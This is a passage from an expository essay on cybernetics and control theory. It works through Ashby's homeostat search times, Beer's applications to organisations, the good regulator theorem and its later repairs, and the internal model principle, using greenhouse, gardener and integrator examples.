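Random resetting may also fail to settle. In a later edition Ashby claimed that all isolated deterministic systems move towards equilibrium, but *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* objects that some chaotic systems wander over nearly all their possible states without settling. Still, Battle's *A Mobile Homeostat with Three Degrees of Freedom* extends the method from magnets on a bench to simulations in which the homeostat's design controls a mobile robot that has to stay within range of a light.

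### How long a search takes

Suppose a controller has twenty parts, and each trial has a 1/2 chance of giving any one part a setting that works. The average time to get all twenty right depends mainly on whether the controller can keep the settings that work while it searches for the rest. The times in the last column are based on two to three seconds per trial, as in the homeostat.

| Method | Average number of trials | Average time |
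|---|---|---|
| All twenty must succeed in the same trial | 1,048,576 | 24 to 36 days |
| One part at a time, keeping each success | 40 | 80 to 120 seconds |
| All parts together, each keeping its own success | about 6 | 11 to 17 seconds |

The first figure is 2²⁰ because the chance that all twenty parts succeed together is (1/2)²⁰. The second is 20 × 2 because each part takes two trials on average. Ashby made the same comparison for 1,000 parts at one trial a second, where the first method takes about 3 × 10²⁹¹ centuries. He gave 8 minutes for the second method, but his own formula gives 33; the error doesn't affect his argument.

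Ashby's homeostat is an example of the first method, since all its units affect one another and a setting that suits one may upset the rest. He concluded that a homeostat with as many parts as a brain would have practically no chance of settling. But an infant is almost certain to develop an adult's abilities within twenty years, so it must be able to keep what it has already learned.

A controller can keep a success only if it can judge each part separately and change one part without spoiling another. Ashby observed that the world is full of such separations. Turning a page, for example, does not change the lights or start the table moving. Separate parts learn quickly, but what one part learns may not carry over to another. Ashby describes an experiment in which Parker fed one side of a sea anemone's mouth alternate pieces of meat and filter paper soaked in meat juice. After eight or ten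 trials the anemone learned to reject the paper on that side, but the other side then accepted it and had to learn the difference for itself.

A search can be faster still if each test rules out half the remaining possibilities. Ashby imagined looking for one particular atom among the roughly 10⁷³ in the visible universe. If each one-second test showed which half of the remaining atoms contained it, the search would take just over four minutes. The homeostat cannot use this method, because a failed trial rules out only the combination tried.

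### When the environment changes too soon

All these times assume that a setting that works today will still work when the search is over. Let *N* be the number of parts, *p* the chance that a trial succeeds for one part, and *d* the length of a trial. Settling the parts in turn then takes *Nd*/*p* on average, and never less than *Nd*. If the environment changes at intervals of *L*, and each change upsets every part, the search can never finish when *L* is less than *Nd*. When *L* is well above *Nd*/*p*, the controller has all its parts working for about

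1 − *Nd*/(*pL*)

of the time. For the twenty parts with *p* = 1/2, the results are as follows.

| Trials between changes | Chance of finishing before the next change | Share of time with all parts working |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5% | 0.2% |
| 40 | 56% | 6% |
| 60 | 99.7% | 33% |
| 400 | nearly 100% | 90% |

If the environment changes as often as the average search finishes, the controller works only 6% of the time. To work 90% of the time, it needs an environment that stays the same for ten times as long as the search. Shorter trials would help, but Ashby noted that a trial must last long enough to show whether it has succeeded or failed. A change that upset only one part would be much easier to deal with, since that part would take two trials on average to repair.

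A search that starts again at each new position therefore cannot follow a target that moves all the time. It can still find the settings for a faster controller that follows the target. Di Paolo (2006) describes ultrastability in this way, as suited to frequent small disturbances of the main variables and only occasional changes in the conditions that govern them. Ordinary feedback corrects for the disturbances, and changing the controller's settings deals with the new conditions. For example, a steersman corrects for every wave but has to relearn the helm only after changing ships.

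The homeostat also loses its old settings, so if it adapts to one environment and then to another, it has to start afresh when the first comes back. It can instead find a single setting that suits both, as it did when Ashby kept reversing one of its connections. But such settings soon become very rare as the number of environments grows. If one setting in ten suits any given environment, and finding it takes a second on average, finding a setting that suits three environments takes about a minute and a half, and finding one that suits twenty takes 3.2 billion centuries.

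A controller that remembered which setting worked in which environment would not have to repeat its searches, as long as it could recognise each environment when it returned. A model lets the controller try settings quickly and harmlessly, so it could also help in a new environment that differs from earlier ones in a familiar way, such as when one outlet of the reservoir becomes wider. But if the change has made the model wrong, the controller must first correct the model from new observations, which it has to wait for.

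### Stafford Beer and organisations

Stafford Beer, a British management consultant, applied Ashby's law to firms and governments. He wrote in 1968 that a control must be able to generate as much variety as the situation it controls (quoted in Berrisford, *Beer's ideas*). Managers who have too little variety can *amplify* their own or *attenuate* the variety that reaches them. For example, they can amplify by training staff to deal with more kinds of request, and attenuate by offering fewer products or by having staff report a weekly total instead of every sale.

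Beer regarded companies as homeostats, full of feedback loops and with survival as their goal. After Salvador Allende became president of Chile in 1970, his government hired Beer for a project called Cybersyn, to help it manage the hundreds of companies it planned to nationalise.

In his 1973 lectures, *Designing Freedom*, Beer used an argument much like the limit on searching. According to a summary by Strix Research, he held that institutions take time to settle after a disturbance, and that disturbances now arrive faster than institutions can settle. An institution that never reaches a stable state cannot learn one. The reasoning is sound if the disturbances upset the whole institution. To apply it to a particular institution, somebody would have to measure its settling time and the time between disturbances, and check how much of the institution each disturbance affects.

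Some of Beer's examples use "variety" loosely. Anagora's *The 1973 CBC Massey Lectures, "Designing Freedom"* describes a department store that absorbs its customers' variety by having enough staff to serve them all. But a hundred customers who all want the same shoes need only one kind of response, so a shop with too few assistants for them has a workload problem, like the heater that is too weak for a blizzard. Beer is closer to Ashby's meaning when he says that an occasional vote is not "a big enough variety amplifier" (quoted in shiftN's *Systems Library*). A voter who chooses among four candidates every five years sends at most 2 bits in that time, however many opinions the voter has.

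Berrisford objects that such counts are rarely possible. A large business may keep track of thousands of kinds of variable, so its variety is "incalculable, and well-nigh infinite". He adds that Beer also faced the difficulty that forces outside the manager's control act on the same organisation.

A system's size alone does not rule out measuring its variety, because a thousand yes-or-no variables have a variety of just 1,000 bits. It is harder to decide, as with Ashby's dictator, which outcomes are acceptable and which differences among customers, suppliers or citizens call for different responses. A shop that keeps losing customers might need better-trained assistants or a shorter catalogue, and the concept of variety does not help to choose between them.

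## The good regulator theorem

Craik thought it likely that brains use small-scale models, but he left open whether a controller could do without one. Conant and Ashby tried to settle the question in 1970 with a theorem, from which they drew the conclusion in their paper's title, "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System". They wrote that model-making had changed "from optional to compulsory". In their view, someone designing an airport traffic controller could start by building a model without worrying that the work would be wasted, and nobody could still question whether the brain models its environment.

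The theorem is much narrower than the paper's title suggests. It applies only to regulators that do as well as possible and contain no needless randomness, and it shows that their responses are a function of the states of the system they regulate. Some writers still take the title's claim at face value. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) rejects the theorem as an argument for machine consciousness but "grants entirely" that regulation requires an internal model.

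### States, responses and outcomes

Conant and Ashby write S for the events in the regulated system, R for the regulator's responses and Z for the outcomes, which Ashby had earlier called E. At an airport, the disturbances D include snow and mechanical emergencies, S includes the positions of the aircraft and the fuel left in their tanks, and R is whatever happens in the control tower. A fixed rule, ψ (psi), gives the outcome for each combination of event and response.

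The paper defines success as an outcome in a goal set, G. For every disturbance, the regulator's response and the state the disturbance causes must together produce an outcome in G. The paper writes this as ρ ⊂ [ψ⁻¹(G)]φ, where φ gives the state for each disturbance and ρ gives the response. The mathematical physicist John Baez got stuck on the paper, according to a quotation in a comment on *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), a post by the AI safety researcher John Wentworth. Baez complained that the paper uses basic notation in nonstandard ways and does not clearly state its hypotheses and conclusion, so he worked out his own version of what he guessed was its core. *Homunculomorphisms • 1* (2016), a reply to Baez, reads the formula as selecting the regulator's good moves from the part of the game table that contains goal values.

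In the proof, Conant and Ashby measure success by the entropy of the outcomes, *H*(Z), rather than by this formula. They also mention the root-mean-square size of the outcomes, but they choose entropy because it also works for outcomes that one can classify but not measure, such as the species of fish in a trawl. An optimal regulator is then one that makes *H*(Z) as small as possible.

### The proof

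Suppose a greenhouse has a heater with two settings, and the weather puts the greenhouse into one of four equally likely states.

| State S | Heater off | Heater on |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | too cold | right |
| Rain | too cold | right |
| Cloud | right | too hot |
| Sunshine | right | too hot |

The proof takes the table and the probabilities of the states, *p*(S), as given. It describes a regulator by the probability of each response in each state, *p*(R|S). Most of the proof establishes the lemma that, in any one state, all the responses an optimal regulator uses lead to the same outcome.

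Suppose this were false, so that in some state an optimal regulator sometimes uses a response that leads to outcome *z*₁ and sometimes one that leads to a different outcome *z*₂. Let *z*₁ be at least as common overall as *z*₂. If the regulator used the first response slightly more often in that state, and the second slightly less, *z*₁ would become more common and *z*₂ less common. This would lower the entropy of the outcomes, because making two probabilities more unequal while their sum stays the same always lowers entropy. The regulator was therefore not optimal.

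Suppose the greenhouse regulator makes the right choice in snow, rain and cloud but turns the heater on one time in ten in sunshine. The temperature is right 97.5% of the time and too high 2.5%, so its entropy is 0.17 bits. If the regulator always leaves the heater off in sunshine, the entropy falls to zero.

The lemma still allows a regulator to choose at random among responses that lead to the same outcome. For each state, Conant and Ashby keep one of these responses and discard the rest, which does not change the outcomes. The regulator now has exactly one response for each state, so its behaviour is a mapping *h* from S to R. They call this the simplest optimal regulator.

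For the greenhouse, *h* sends snow and rain to "on", and cloud and sunshine to "off". The four states have an entropy of 2 bits, and the responses have 1 bit. The regulator merges the states into two classes because the differences within each class do not affect the correct response.

### How little the word "model" means here

Conant and Ashby's examples of models include a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral, a map of Switzerland with exaggerated heights, a subway map that shows only the connections, and an electrical network that imitates the flow of underground water in Arizona. They found no natural boundary between models and other things, and conceded that one could make almost any assertion true, including the one in their title, by adjusting the definitions. Under the definition they chose, R models S if R's actions are S's actions "as seen through a mapping".

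The isomorphism claimed in the paper's abstract would have to be one-to-one, but the greenhouse's *h* merges states. It need not even be a homomorphism of the kind Ashby had defined for machines, in which each merged state must always be followed by the same merged state. Suppose the weather goes through snow, rain, cloud and sunshine in a fixed cycle. When snow turns to rain the heater stays on, but when rain turns to cloud it goes off. Someone who knew only the heater's present setting could not predict the next one, even though the weather is perfectly predictable.

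The theorem also doesn't restrict how the regulator works internally. The pump controller with a million-entry table and the one that adds up the flows from twenty outlets give the same responses, so they have the same *h*, but only the second is a small-scale model in Craik's sense. Wentworth said the 1970 paper has "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen on a math paper". On Wentworth's reading, Conant and Ashby proved only that a simplest optimal regulator is equivalent to one that first works out the state and then chooses a response. A regulator that just copied its input to its output could qualify.

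The "model" becomes even emptier if we add vents to the greenhouse that open by themselves when the air gets warm, so that the heater can never overheat it.

| State S | Heater off | Heater on |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | too cold | right |
| Rain | too cold | right |
| Cloud | right | right |
| Sunshine | right | right |

A heater that is always on now succeeds in every state. Its *h* sends all four states to the same response, which carries no information about the weather, but by Conant and Ashby's definition the heater is still a model of the greenhouse. The vents serve the same purpose as the tortoise's shell. The definition of simplicity excludes only randomness, so a regulator that turns the heater off in sunshine, where this makes no difference, counts as being as simple as one that never turns it off.

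Thobani, in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, gives a similar example. A golf green slopes so that the ball always rolls into the hole, whatever the angle of the putter. A putter fixed at 63 degrees is an optimal regulator, and its angle is a function of the hole's position, but it does not model that position in any interesting sense. According to Thobani, a model has to make predictions that stand for variables in the target system and that an agent can use to guide its behaviour. Some psychologists have cited the theorem as proof that the brain needs models, meaning models for imagining possible futures. The proof does not support this use, because *h* makes no predictions.

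### Which regulators the proof leaves out

Conant and Ashby point out that some optimal regulators are not models, although their title says "every good regulator". In the vented greenhouse, a heater whose setting is decided by a coin toss in cloud and sunshine does as well as any other, and its responses are not a function of the state. They call such regulators "unnecessarily complex". Thobani replies that a regulator without noise could be harder to build than a noisy one, and that the proof shows only that if a good regulator exists, then some good regulator is a function of S.

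The theorem also does not cover regulators that fall short of the optimum, as most real regulators do. The heater that makes a mistake one time in ten in sunshine is useful, but the proof establishes nothing about it, not even that its behaviour must be close to a mapping. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) calls the theorem's premises "highly unlikely to hold in real-world settings". *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025), which takes a different approach based on the beliefs that one can attribute to a regulator, notes that researchers in artificial life have built many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model.

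A more serious restriction is that the regulator must know the state. One of Conant and Ashby's examples is a hunter shooting at a pheasant, where S includes the movement of the bird and the gun. The hunter sees these only partly, but the proof gives the regulator a separate set of probabilities for every state, as if it could see S exactly. Wentworth objects that the paper describes a problem in which the regulator acts on its inputs, then solves an easier one without mentioning the change. Conant and Ashby say the theorem applies equally to error-controlled regulators, though Wentworth considers its content trivial in that case.

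Ashby had elsewhere required a regulator to keep outcomes within the desired limits, but minimising entropy does not ensure this. The commenter who quoted Baez imagines streets that tend to fill with garbage. A regulator that tries to clear the garbage succeeds only some of the time, whereas one that does nothing gets the same result every day, so doing nothing is better by the theorem's criterion. The same can happen in the greenhouse if the heater is so powerful that it makes the greenhouse too hot in every state, while leaving it off gives the right temperature except in snow. Leaving it off is right three-quarters of the time and has an entropy of 0.81 bits. Leaving it on has zero entropy because the greenhouse is too hot every day, so it counts as the better regulator even though it overheats the plants.

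Thobani reports that a reviewer defended the paper by suggesting that Conant and Ashby may have thought the hard part was keeping the outcome within a narrow range, and that the position of the range could be chosen freely. This fits Ashby's habit of assuming that someone else had already set the goal. But the range can't be chosen freely with the powerful heater, because the only outcome it can hold constant is the wrong one.

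### Acting on incomplete information

Wentworth repaired the theorem in stages, first by giving the regulator some information X instead of the state S. If X is enough to work out S exactly, the original proof still works, and the simplest optimal regulator ignores everything in X that has no bearing on S.

If X leaves S uncertain, Wentworth replaces the goal of low entropy with high expected utility, where utility measures how good an outcome is. The regulator can then choose the best response to each value of X separately. That response depends on X only through the *posterior*, *P*(S|X), the probability of each state given X. If a falling barometer and a clear sky each imply a 40% chance of frost, the best response to both is the same. The simplest optimal regulator is therefore a function of the posterior.

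The step is harder with entropy, because the choice after one reading affects which choice is best after another. Suppose a heater always produces 18°C after one reading and always 22°C after another. The temperature is certain after either reading, but if the two readings are equally common, its overall entropy is 1 bit. Wentworth was not sure the result would hold for entropy, but Harwood proved that it does in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*.

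Harwood argues that if a regulator chooses randomly between two responses to the same input, the resulting distribution of outcomes is a mixture of the two it would get by always using one or the other. A mixture's entropy is never below the lower of the two entropies, so the regulator does at least as well by always using the better response. The proof also allows the outcome to depend partly on chance, and it drops Conant and Ashby's simplifying assumption that all optimal regulators produce the same distribution of outcomes. Harwood stresses that the result concerns only the relation between a regulator's inputs and outputs, not its internal structure.

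### When a regulator has to store a model

Wentworth's final version does cover the regulator's internal workings. Information X arrives first, and the regulator has to store whatever it will need from X in a memory, M. Later, a second piece of information, Y, determines which task the regulator faces. The regulator chooses a response only after Y arrives.

For example, a gardener reads instruments in the afternoon and leaves a note for an assistant. In the evening a plant arrives, and the assistant has to decide whether to cover it for the night. Using the cover costs £1, and a frost will kill an uncovered plant. Covering the plant is worthwhile if its value times the chance of frost is more than £1. The readings always imply one of three chances of frost, and the plant may be worth £2 or £5.

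| Chance of frost | £2 plant | £5 plant |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | leave | leave |
| 40% | leave | cover |
| 80% | cover | cover |

If only £2 plants ever arrived, the gardener could write "cover" or "leave", and the note would not distinguish a 10% chance of frost from a 40% chance. If either plant may arrive, the note must distinguish all three chances, because each pair of rows differs in at least one column. The shortest adequate note leaves out everything else about the readings, so two sets of readings that both imply a 40% chance produce the same note.

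The general proof uses the same two steps to show that M differs exactly when the posterior over S differs. If two values of X give the same posterior, they require the same response in every possible task, so a memory that stores as little as possible has the same value for both. If they give different posteriors, at least one possible task requires different responses, so M must differ too.

This result depends on all four conditions Wentworth lists. The regulator must act optimally, keep early information for later use, and store as little as it can, and the later tasks must be varied enough to make every difference between posteriors matter. Without the limit on storage, for example, a gardener with plenty of paper could copy out all the readings and leave the assistant to interpret them, so the note would not have to summarize the chance of frost.

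The variety of tasks is the most demanding condition. *Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For* argues that a regulator needs to model only what affects its utility. If wind speed makes no difference to any plant, the shortest note omits it, even if wind matters to the weather. Wentworth's theorem doesn't contradict this, because it assumes that some task depends on each difference. Anyone who applies the theorem must show that the regulator faces such a range of tasks.

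Even when all the conditions hold, the memory may look nothing like the weather. The gardener could write A, B or C, as long as the assistant knows what to do for each letter and plant. The letters carry the posterior because they match the three chances one to one, but they have no parts that interact as air and moisture do. This result is stronger than what Conant and Ashby proved, since M can be constant only if X carries no information about S. But the memory is still less than Craik's small-scale model, which one can run to predict what will happen next.

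Wentworth expects that one could apply the result to most neural networks, after some careful work to match the variables. X would be the training data, M the network's weights, and Y a new input. But training does not normally produce a network that is exactly optimal and stores the least possible information, so the theorem does not apply directly.

### Histories as states

The physicist James Crutchfield also revisits the 1970 paper in *Requisite Complexity*, reading it in light of later work on nonlinear dynamics, information theory and *computational mechanics*, which studies how much an observer must store to predict a process. Computational mechanics groups histories into *causal states*. Two histories are in the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for everything that could happen afterwards. A causal state is much like Wentworth's M, except that it concerns the whole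 future of a process instead of a single state S.

Suppose each night is either frosty or frost-free, with a 90% chance of being the same as the night before. Only the latest night matters for prediction, so there are two causal states. They are equally common, so a predictor has to store 1 bit to keep track of them. But the past and the future share only 0.53 bits of information, because one night in ten breaks the pattern. *Computational Mechanics*, a slide on the website of Crutchfield's university, states that, in general, the shared information never exceeds the entropy of the causal states, and that optimal prediction requires storing an amount equal to that entropy. An engineer who used the shared information to decide how much memory to provide would therefore provide too little.

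Boyd, Mandal and Crutchfield (2016), in *Leveraging Environmental Correlations*, use this idea to reinterpret requisite variety. They ask what range of histories an agent must recognise in its environment to benefit thermodynamically from it. On this view, the variety an agent faces includes situations that look the same now but have different pasts. For example, a frost-free afternoon may call for a cover after a frosty night but not after a mild one.

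### A version based on description length

Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, objects that the 1970 paper defines "model" and "good" too loosely, and offers a replacement that needs no probabilities for the states. Ruffini measures the complexity of a record of outcomes as the length, in bits, of the shortest program that would print it. A good regulator makes this length shorter than it would be with the regulator switched off, and Δ is the difference. The regulator contains a model of its world if knowing the regulator shortens the shortest description of the world. The number of bits saved is the shared information, *M*(W:R).

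Ruffini assumes that shorter programs are more probable, each extra bit halving the probability. Given the record with the regulator on, the probability of any particular pair of world and regulator is then at most

*C* × 2^(*M*(W:R) − Δ),

where *C* is a constant. Ruffini concludes that a large Δ makes it exponentially unlikely that the regulator shares little information with the world.

An ordinary thermostat casts doubt on this conclusion. Suppose a 1,000-bit program describes the thermostat, and a year of room temperatures takes 1,000,000 bits to describe without the thermostat and 10,000 with it. Δ is then 990,000, but the shared information cannot be much more than the 1,000 bits in the thermostat's description. By Ruffini's reasoning, such a thermostat should be almost impossible. The bound still holds because, as Ruffini explains, its probability is based only on the record with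 the regulator on. Someone who has also seen the unregulated record knows that the weather is complicated, and can reasonably believe that the thermostat is simple.

### If the system changes

The original proof assumes that the probabilities of the states, *p*(S), stay constant. Conant and Ashby thought this was stricter than necessary. They argued that if the probabilities change slowly, the theorem holds over any period in which *p*(S) is nearly constant, and the best mapping *h* changes from one period to the next. A system that varies with time would then need "a time-varying model".

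In many cases *h* doesn't have to change. The first greenhouse needs its heater on when it snows, whether that happens once a year or every day. A regulator that can see the state and has a fixed goal needs only the best response to each state, regardless of how often each state occurs.

When entropy is the measure, *h* may depend on *p*(S), but not always for a good reason. Suppose a room is always at 18°C in state A and always at 22°C in state B, whatever the heater does, and the heater can produce either temperature in state C. To minimise the entropy, it should produce 18°C in C when A is more common than B, and 22°C when B is more common. Someone who wanted the room at 18°C would choose 18°C in C regardless of which was more common.

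The remark makes better sense for a regulator that cannot see the state. Suppose a barometer falls before 80% of frosty nights and 20% of frost-free ones. A fall means an 80% chance of frost in winter, when half the nights are frosty, but a 31% chance in spring, when one night in ten is frosty. The gardener should therefore cover a £2 plant after a fall in winter but not in spring. The mapping from readings to responses has to vary with the season, but the 1970 proof does not apply to this case because it assumes that the regulator knows S.

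If the changes follow a pattern, redrawing the boundary of the system can make the mapping constant again, as Ashby did with the mains voltage. With the date included in X, one fixed rule covers both seasons. Conant and Ashby allow for this when they note that their variables may depend on earlier events. A change with no known pattern is harder to handle, because the regulator must discover it from observations. After 100 nights, an estimate of a 50% frost rate has a standard error of 5 percentage points, but the observations are on average about 50 nights old. Using fewer nights would make the estimate more up to date but less precise.

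The effects of the responses can also change. If someone rewires the heater so that "off" turns it on, the correct *h* reverses, although the weather has not changed. The remark about slow change covers only *p*(S), and the proof takes ψ as given.

The proof does not describe how a regulator would get from one mapping to the next. It compares all possible sets of response probabilities and selects the best, as a designer with complete knowledge could. Harwood writes in a comment that these theorems "concern optimal behaviour, not how that behaviour is learned". But the abstract of the 1970 paper states that a successful and efficient brain "must proceed, in learning, by the formation of a model". The homeostat is a counterexample to this as a general rule about learning, since it finds workable settings by random trials without using a model. If it settled on a setting that happened to be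 optimal and free of needless randomness, that setting would count as a model by Conant and Ashby's definition. The theorem does not apply to a homeostat that is still searching, because it is not yet an optimal regulator.

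## The internal model principle

Under Conant and Ashby's definition, a heater that is always on can count as a model of a greenhouse. Control engineers have a theorem with a stricter requirement, that the model be a mechanism that can generate a changing signal by itself. Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham set it out in papers from 1975 and 1976 and named it the *internal model principle*.

### What the theorem requires

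The theorem assumes a linear *plant*, the system the controller acts on, and a linear *signal generator*, a fixed rule that produces every disturbance and target value the controller will face. The designer knows the generator's rule but not its starting state. For example, the designer may know that a disturbance is constant but not whether it is 3 or −7. The controller must bring the error to zero from any starting state, even after small changes in the plant.

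Francis and Wonham proved that a controller can meet this demand only if it has feedback from the error and a copy of the generator. *Internal Models in Control, Bioengineering, and Neuroscience* (Bin, Huang and colleagues, 2022) quotes their phrase for the copy, "a suitably reduplicated model of the dynamic structure of the exogenous signals". Exogenous signals come from outside the loop. "Reduplicated" means that a controller with several errors to remove needs a copy for each.

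In a simple example, the error at step *t* is

*y*(*t*) = *u*(*t*) + *d*(*t*),

where *d* is the disturbance and *u* is the controller's correction. *Integral control* changes the correction at each step in proportion to the error:

*u*(*t*+1) = *u*(*t*) − *k* *y*(*t*).

If the disturbance is constant, the two equations give *y*(*t*+1) = (1 − *k*)*y*(*t*). With *k* = 0.5, a disturbance of 8 produces errors of 8, 4, 2, 1 and so on. The correction approaches −8 and stays there, although the controller by then receives almost no input. An integrator without input holds its last value, so it can generate a constant signal, and this is the entire internal model in this case.

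This controller cannot eliminate the error caused by a ramp. If the disturbance rises by *c* at every step, the error obeys *y*(*t*+1) = (1 − *k*)*y*(*t*) + *c* and settles at *c*/*k*, which is 2 for *c* = 1 and *k* = 0.5. Raising *k* reduces this steady error, but at *k* = 2 the controller overcorrects so much that the error no longer settles, so for *c* = 1 the steady error is always above 0.5.

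A second integrator, which stores the correction's rate of change, removes the lag. The table shows the error for a ramp that starts at zero and rises by 1 per step.

| Step | One integrator | Two integrators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1.88 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 0.002 |

A sine wave needs an oscillator at its own frequency. Against a wave that repeats every six steps, the single integrator with *k* = 0.5 is worse than useless, since the error is 15% larger than it would be with no control. But such a wave follows a simple rule, in which each value is the previous one minus the one before that, as in 0, 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0. A controller can use the same rule:

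| Disturbance | Its rule | A controller that removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | *d*(*t*+1) = *d*(*t*) | *u*(*t*+1) = *u*(*t*) − 0.5*y*(*t*) |
| Ramp | *d*(*t*+1) = 2*d*(*t*) − *d*(*t*−1) | *u*(*t*+1) = 2*u*(*t*) − *u*(*t*−1) − 1.5*y*(*t*) + *y*(*t*−1) |
| Six-step wave | *d*(*t*+1) = *d*(*t*) − *d*(*t*−1) | *u*(*t*+1) = *u*(*t*) − *u*(*t*−1) − 0.5*y*(*t*) + *y*(*t*−1) |

Each controller applies the disturbance's rule to its own past corrections, then adds terms that depend on the error. Once the controller has started, these terms halve the error at every step. As the error shrinks toward zero, so do the terms, until the copied rule alone produces the corrections.

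### Why the copy is necessary

A controller that senses only the error has no input when the error is zero. Its output must still cancel the disturbance, so it must be able to generate the cancelling signal on its own. Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, proves a version of this for finite-state systems. He defines error feedback as an arrangement in which outside events affect the controller only when the system is off target.

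The robustness requirement matters because a regulator can cancel a disturbance exactly without containing a copy of its generator. A cause-controlled regulator, for example, could measure the disturbance and set *u* = −*d*. But if the actuator loses a fifth of its strength, a fifth of the disturbance gets through. With the same loss, the integrator with *k* = 0.5 still brings the error to zero, but more slowly, since each error is now 0.6 times the last instead of 0.5 times. The other two controllers in the table also still bring the error to zero.

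The guarantee covers changes in the plant but not in the controller. If the integrator loses 1% of its stored correction at each step, a constant disturbance leaves a permanent error of 1/51 (about 2%) of the disturbance's size.

Feedback can also reduce an error without an internal model. If the correction acted at once and equalled −99 times the error, only 1% of a disturbance would remain. Wonham notes that this method needs high gain, which often causes instability in a loop with delays, whereas an internal model achieves zero error with moderate gain. A controller with an internal model is more complicated, however, and is designed for particular signals.

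An exchange in *The Internal Model Principle: A Straightforward Explanation* includes the objection that Wonham's abstract theorem assumes its conclusion. The reply largely concedes this, but adds that Wonham considers the assumptions natural for a controller that is doing its job. The objection is fair where error feedback is one of the premises, because the conclusion then follows almost immediately. Wonham's second claim is more substantial. He derives both error feedback and the model from the requirement that regulation stay perfect when the system's parameters change, though he has to assume that the parameters can vary richly enough.

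### Why past errors can be enough

All these controllers sense only the error, yet they bring it arbitrarily close to zero. This seems to contradict Ashby, who argued that error control can never be perfect because a steady outcome gives the regulator no information about the disturbance.

The argument holds for disturbances that keep introducing new information. A six-step wave stops doing so after two values, because any two successive values determine the rest. The early errors carry information about those values, and the controller stores it in its last two corrections. Once a disturbance that follows a known law has started, it adds no further entropy, so the controller can keep working when the error signal carries almost no information. The error never reaches exactly zero, but each halving adds about one bit of precision to the stored values.

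The error returns whenever the disturbance changes unexpectedly. If an otherwise constant disturbance jumps by 1 every 20 steps, each jump causes errors of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, which add up to 2, or an average of 0.1 per step. If the disturbance jumps up or down by 1 at random at every step, the integrator leaves an average squared error of 1.33. No error-controlled regulator could achieve an average squared error below 1, because each jump arrives after the controller has set its correction. Ashby's limit therefore applies to the unpredictable part of a disturbance, and an internal model cancels the predictable part.

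### What the controller models

The internal model copies only the signal's generator, which may be a very small part of the environment. An integrator in a thermostat can cancel the effect of a steady draught or a steady heat leak through the walls, although it represents only that the disturbance is constant and contains nothing that corresponds to doors, walls or the size of the room.

A more elaborate signal requires something closer to Craik's small-scale model. A pump that had to hold a harbour basin at a fixed level against the two-wheel tide described earlier would need a controller with two oscillators, with periods of 12.42 and 12 hours, and an integrator for the average sea level. The oscillators play the same role as the wheels in Kelvin's tide predictor, and they would keep running if someone disconnected the sensor. Wonham cites Craik as a forerunner of the principle, but the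 oscillators do not compare alternative actions, and they represent only those features of the harbour that show up in the tide.

This controller stores five numbers, two for each oscillator and one for the integrator. Ten basins with separate errors would need ten copies, or 50 numbers. *Robust Decoupled Input Filtering for Internal Model Principle-Based Output Regulation* (2026) notes more generally that the model grows with both the generator and the number of regulated outputs. It adds that the principle guarantees only that the error eventually vanishes and gives little information about how the system behaves before then. For example, if a ramp levels off, the controller with two integrators keeps acting as though the ramp were still rising and overshoots by a full step.

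In a nonlinear plant, a perfect copy of the disturbance's generator may be the wrong model. For example, alternating current at 50 Hz heats a wire in pulses at 100 Hz, on top of a constant average, because the heat depends on the square of the current. A controller that had to cancel this heating would need a 100 Hz oscillator and an integrator, and a 50 Hz oscillator would not help. Bin and colleagues explain that the model has to generate the correction that keeps the error at zero, which may be a complicated function of the disturbance.

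They also report a proof that no controller that stores a finite number of quantities can guarantee zero error for nonlinear systems with arbitrary uncertainties in the plant. Ruffini similarly observes that the nonlinear versions need extra assumptions about the plant, without which no complete equivalent of the linear theorem is generally available.

A plant that varies over time causes a similar problem. If a heater's power rises and falls with the mains voltage, the controller must keep adjusting the setting to cancel even a constant heat loss. *Adaptive Robust Output Regulation of Uncertain Linear Time-Varying Systems* (2026) argues that exact control of a broad class of such systems requires more than a fixed linear model of finite size.

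### When the signal leaves the class

A wave that doubles in height or shifts in time still follows the same rule, so the controller recovers after a brief error. This does not apply to waves that follow a different rule. The table shows how the controller built for six-step waves handles other disturbances, all of size 1. Without control, the error would be 1 in every case.

| Disturbance | Size of the lasting error |
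|---|---|
| Wave repeating every 6 steps | 0 |
| Wave repeating every 6.1 steps | 0.03 |
| Wave repeating every 7 steps | 0.31 |
| Wave repeating every 12 steps | 1.18 |
| Constant | 2 |

A slightly wrong model is still useful, but using a badly wrong one can be worse than doing nothing. *Robust Data-Driven Nash Equilibrium Seeking under Partial-Decision Information* (2026) states that in linear control, an inaccurate or incomplete generator usually turns exact regulation into approximate regulation.

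If the designer knows that the disturbance is a single wave but not how often it repeats, the controller can estimate the missing number as it runs. Every such wave obeys

*d*(*t*+1) = *a* *d*(*t*) − *d*(*t*−1),

where *a* depends only on the frequency. In the example, the controller can recover *d* by subtracting its own correction from the error. If three successive values are 4, 5 and 2, then *a* = (4 + 2)/5 = 1.2, so the wave repeats about every 6.8 steps and its next value will be −2.6. With noisy readings, the controller would have to combine many such estimates. Engineers call this an *adaptive internal model*.

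The calculation requires knowing how corrections affect the error. *Data-Driven Adaptive Output Regulation of Unknown Linear Systems* (2025) removes this requirement for linear systems. Its controller updates its internal model from measured inputs and outputs when both the plant and the generator are unknown. *Nonadaptive Learning in Robust Nonlinear Output Regulation* (2026) criticises adaptive designs for requiring the unknown quantities to enter the equations linearly, and proposes an alternative for nonlinear systems. This alternative still assumes that the signal consists of steady oscillations, which excludes ramps.

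An adaptive controller therefore relies on a weaker assumption about the signal. It no longer has to start with the right value of *a*, but *a* must stay constant long enough to be worth estimating. If the frequency drifts, the controller needs either a rule for the drift or estimates that keep up with it. This fits Ashby's remark that a system can adapt only to what is constant.

### Bacteria

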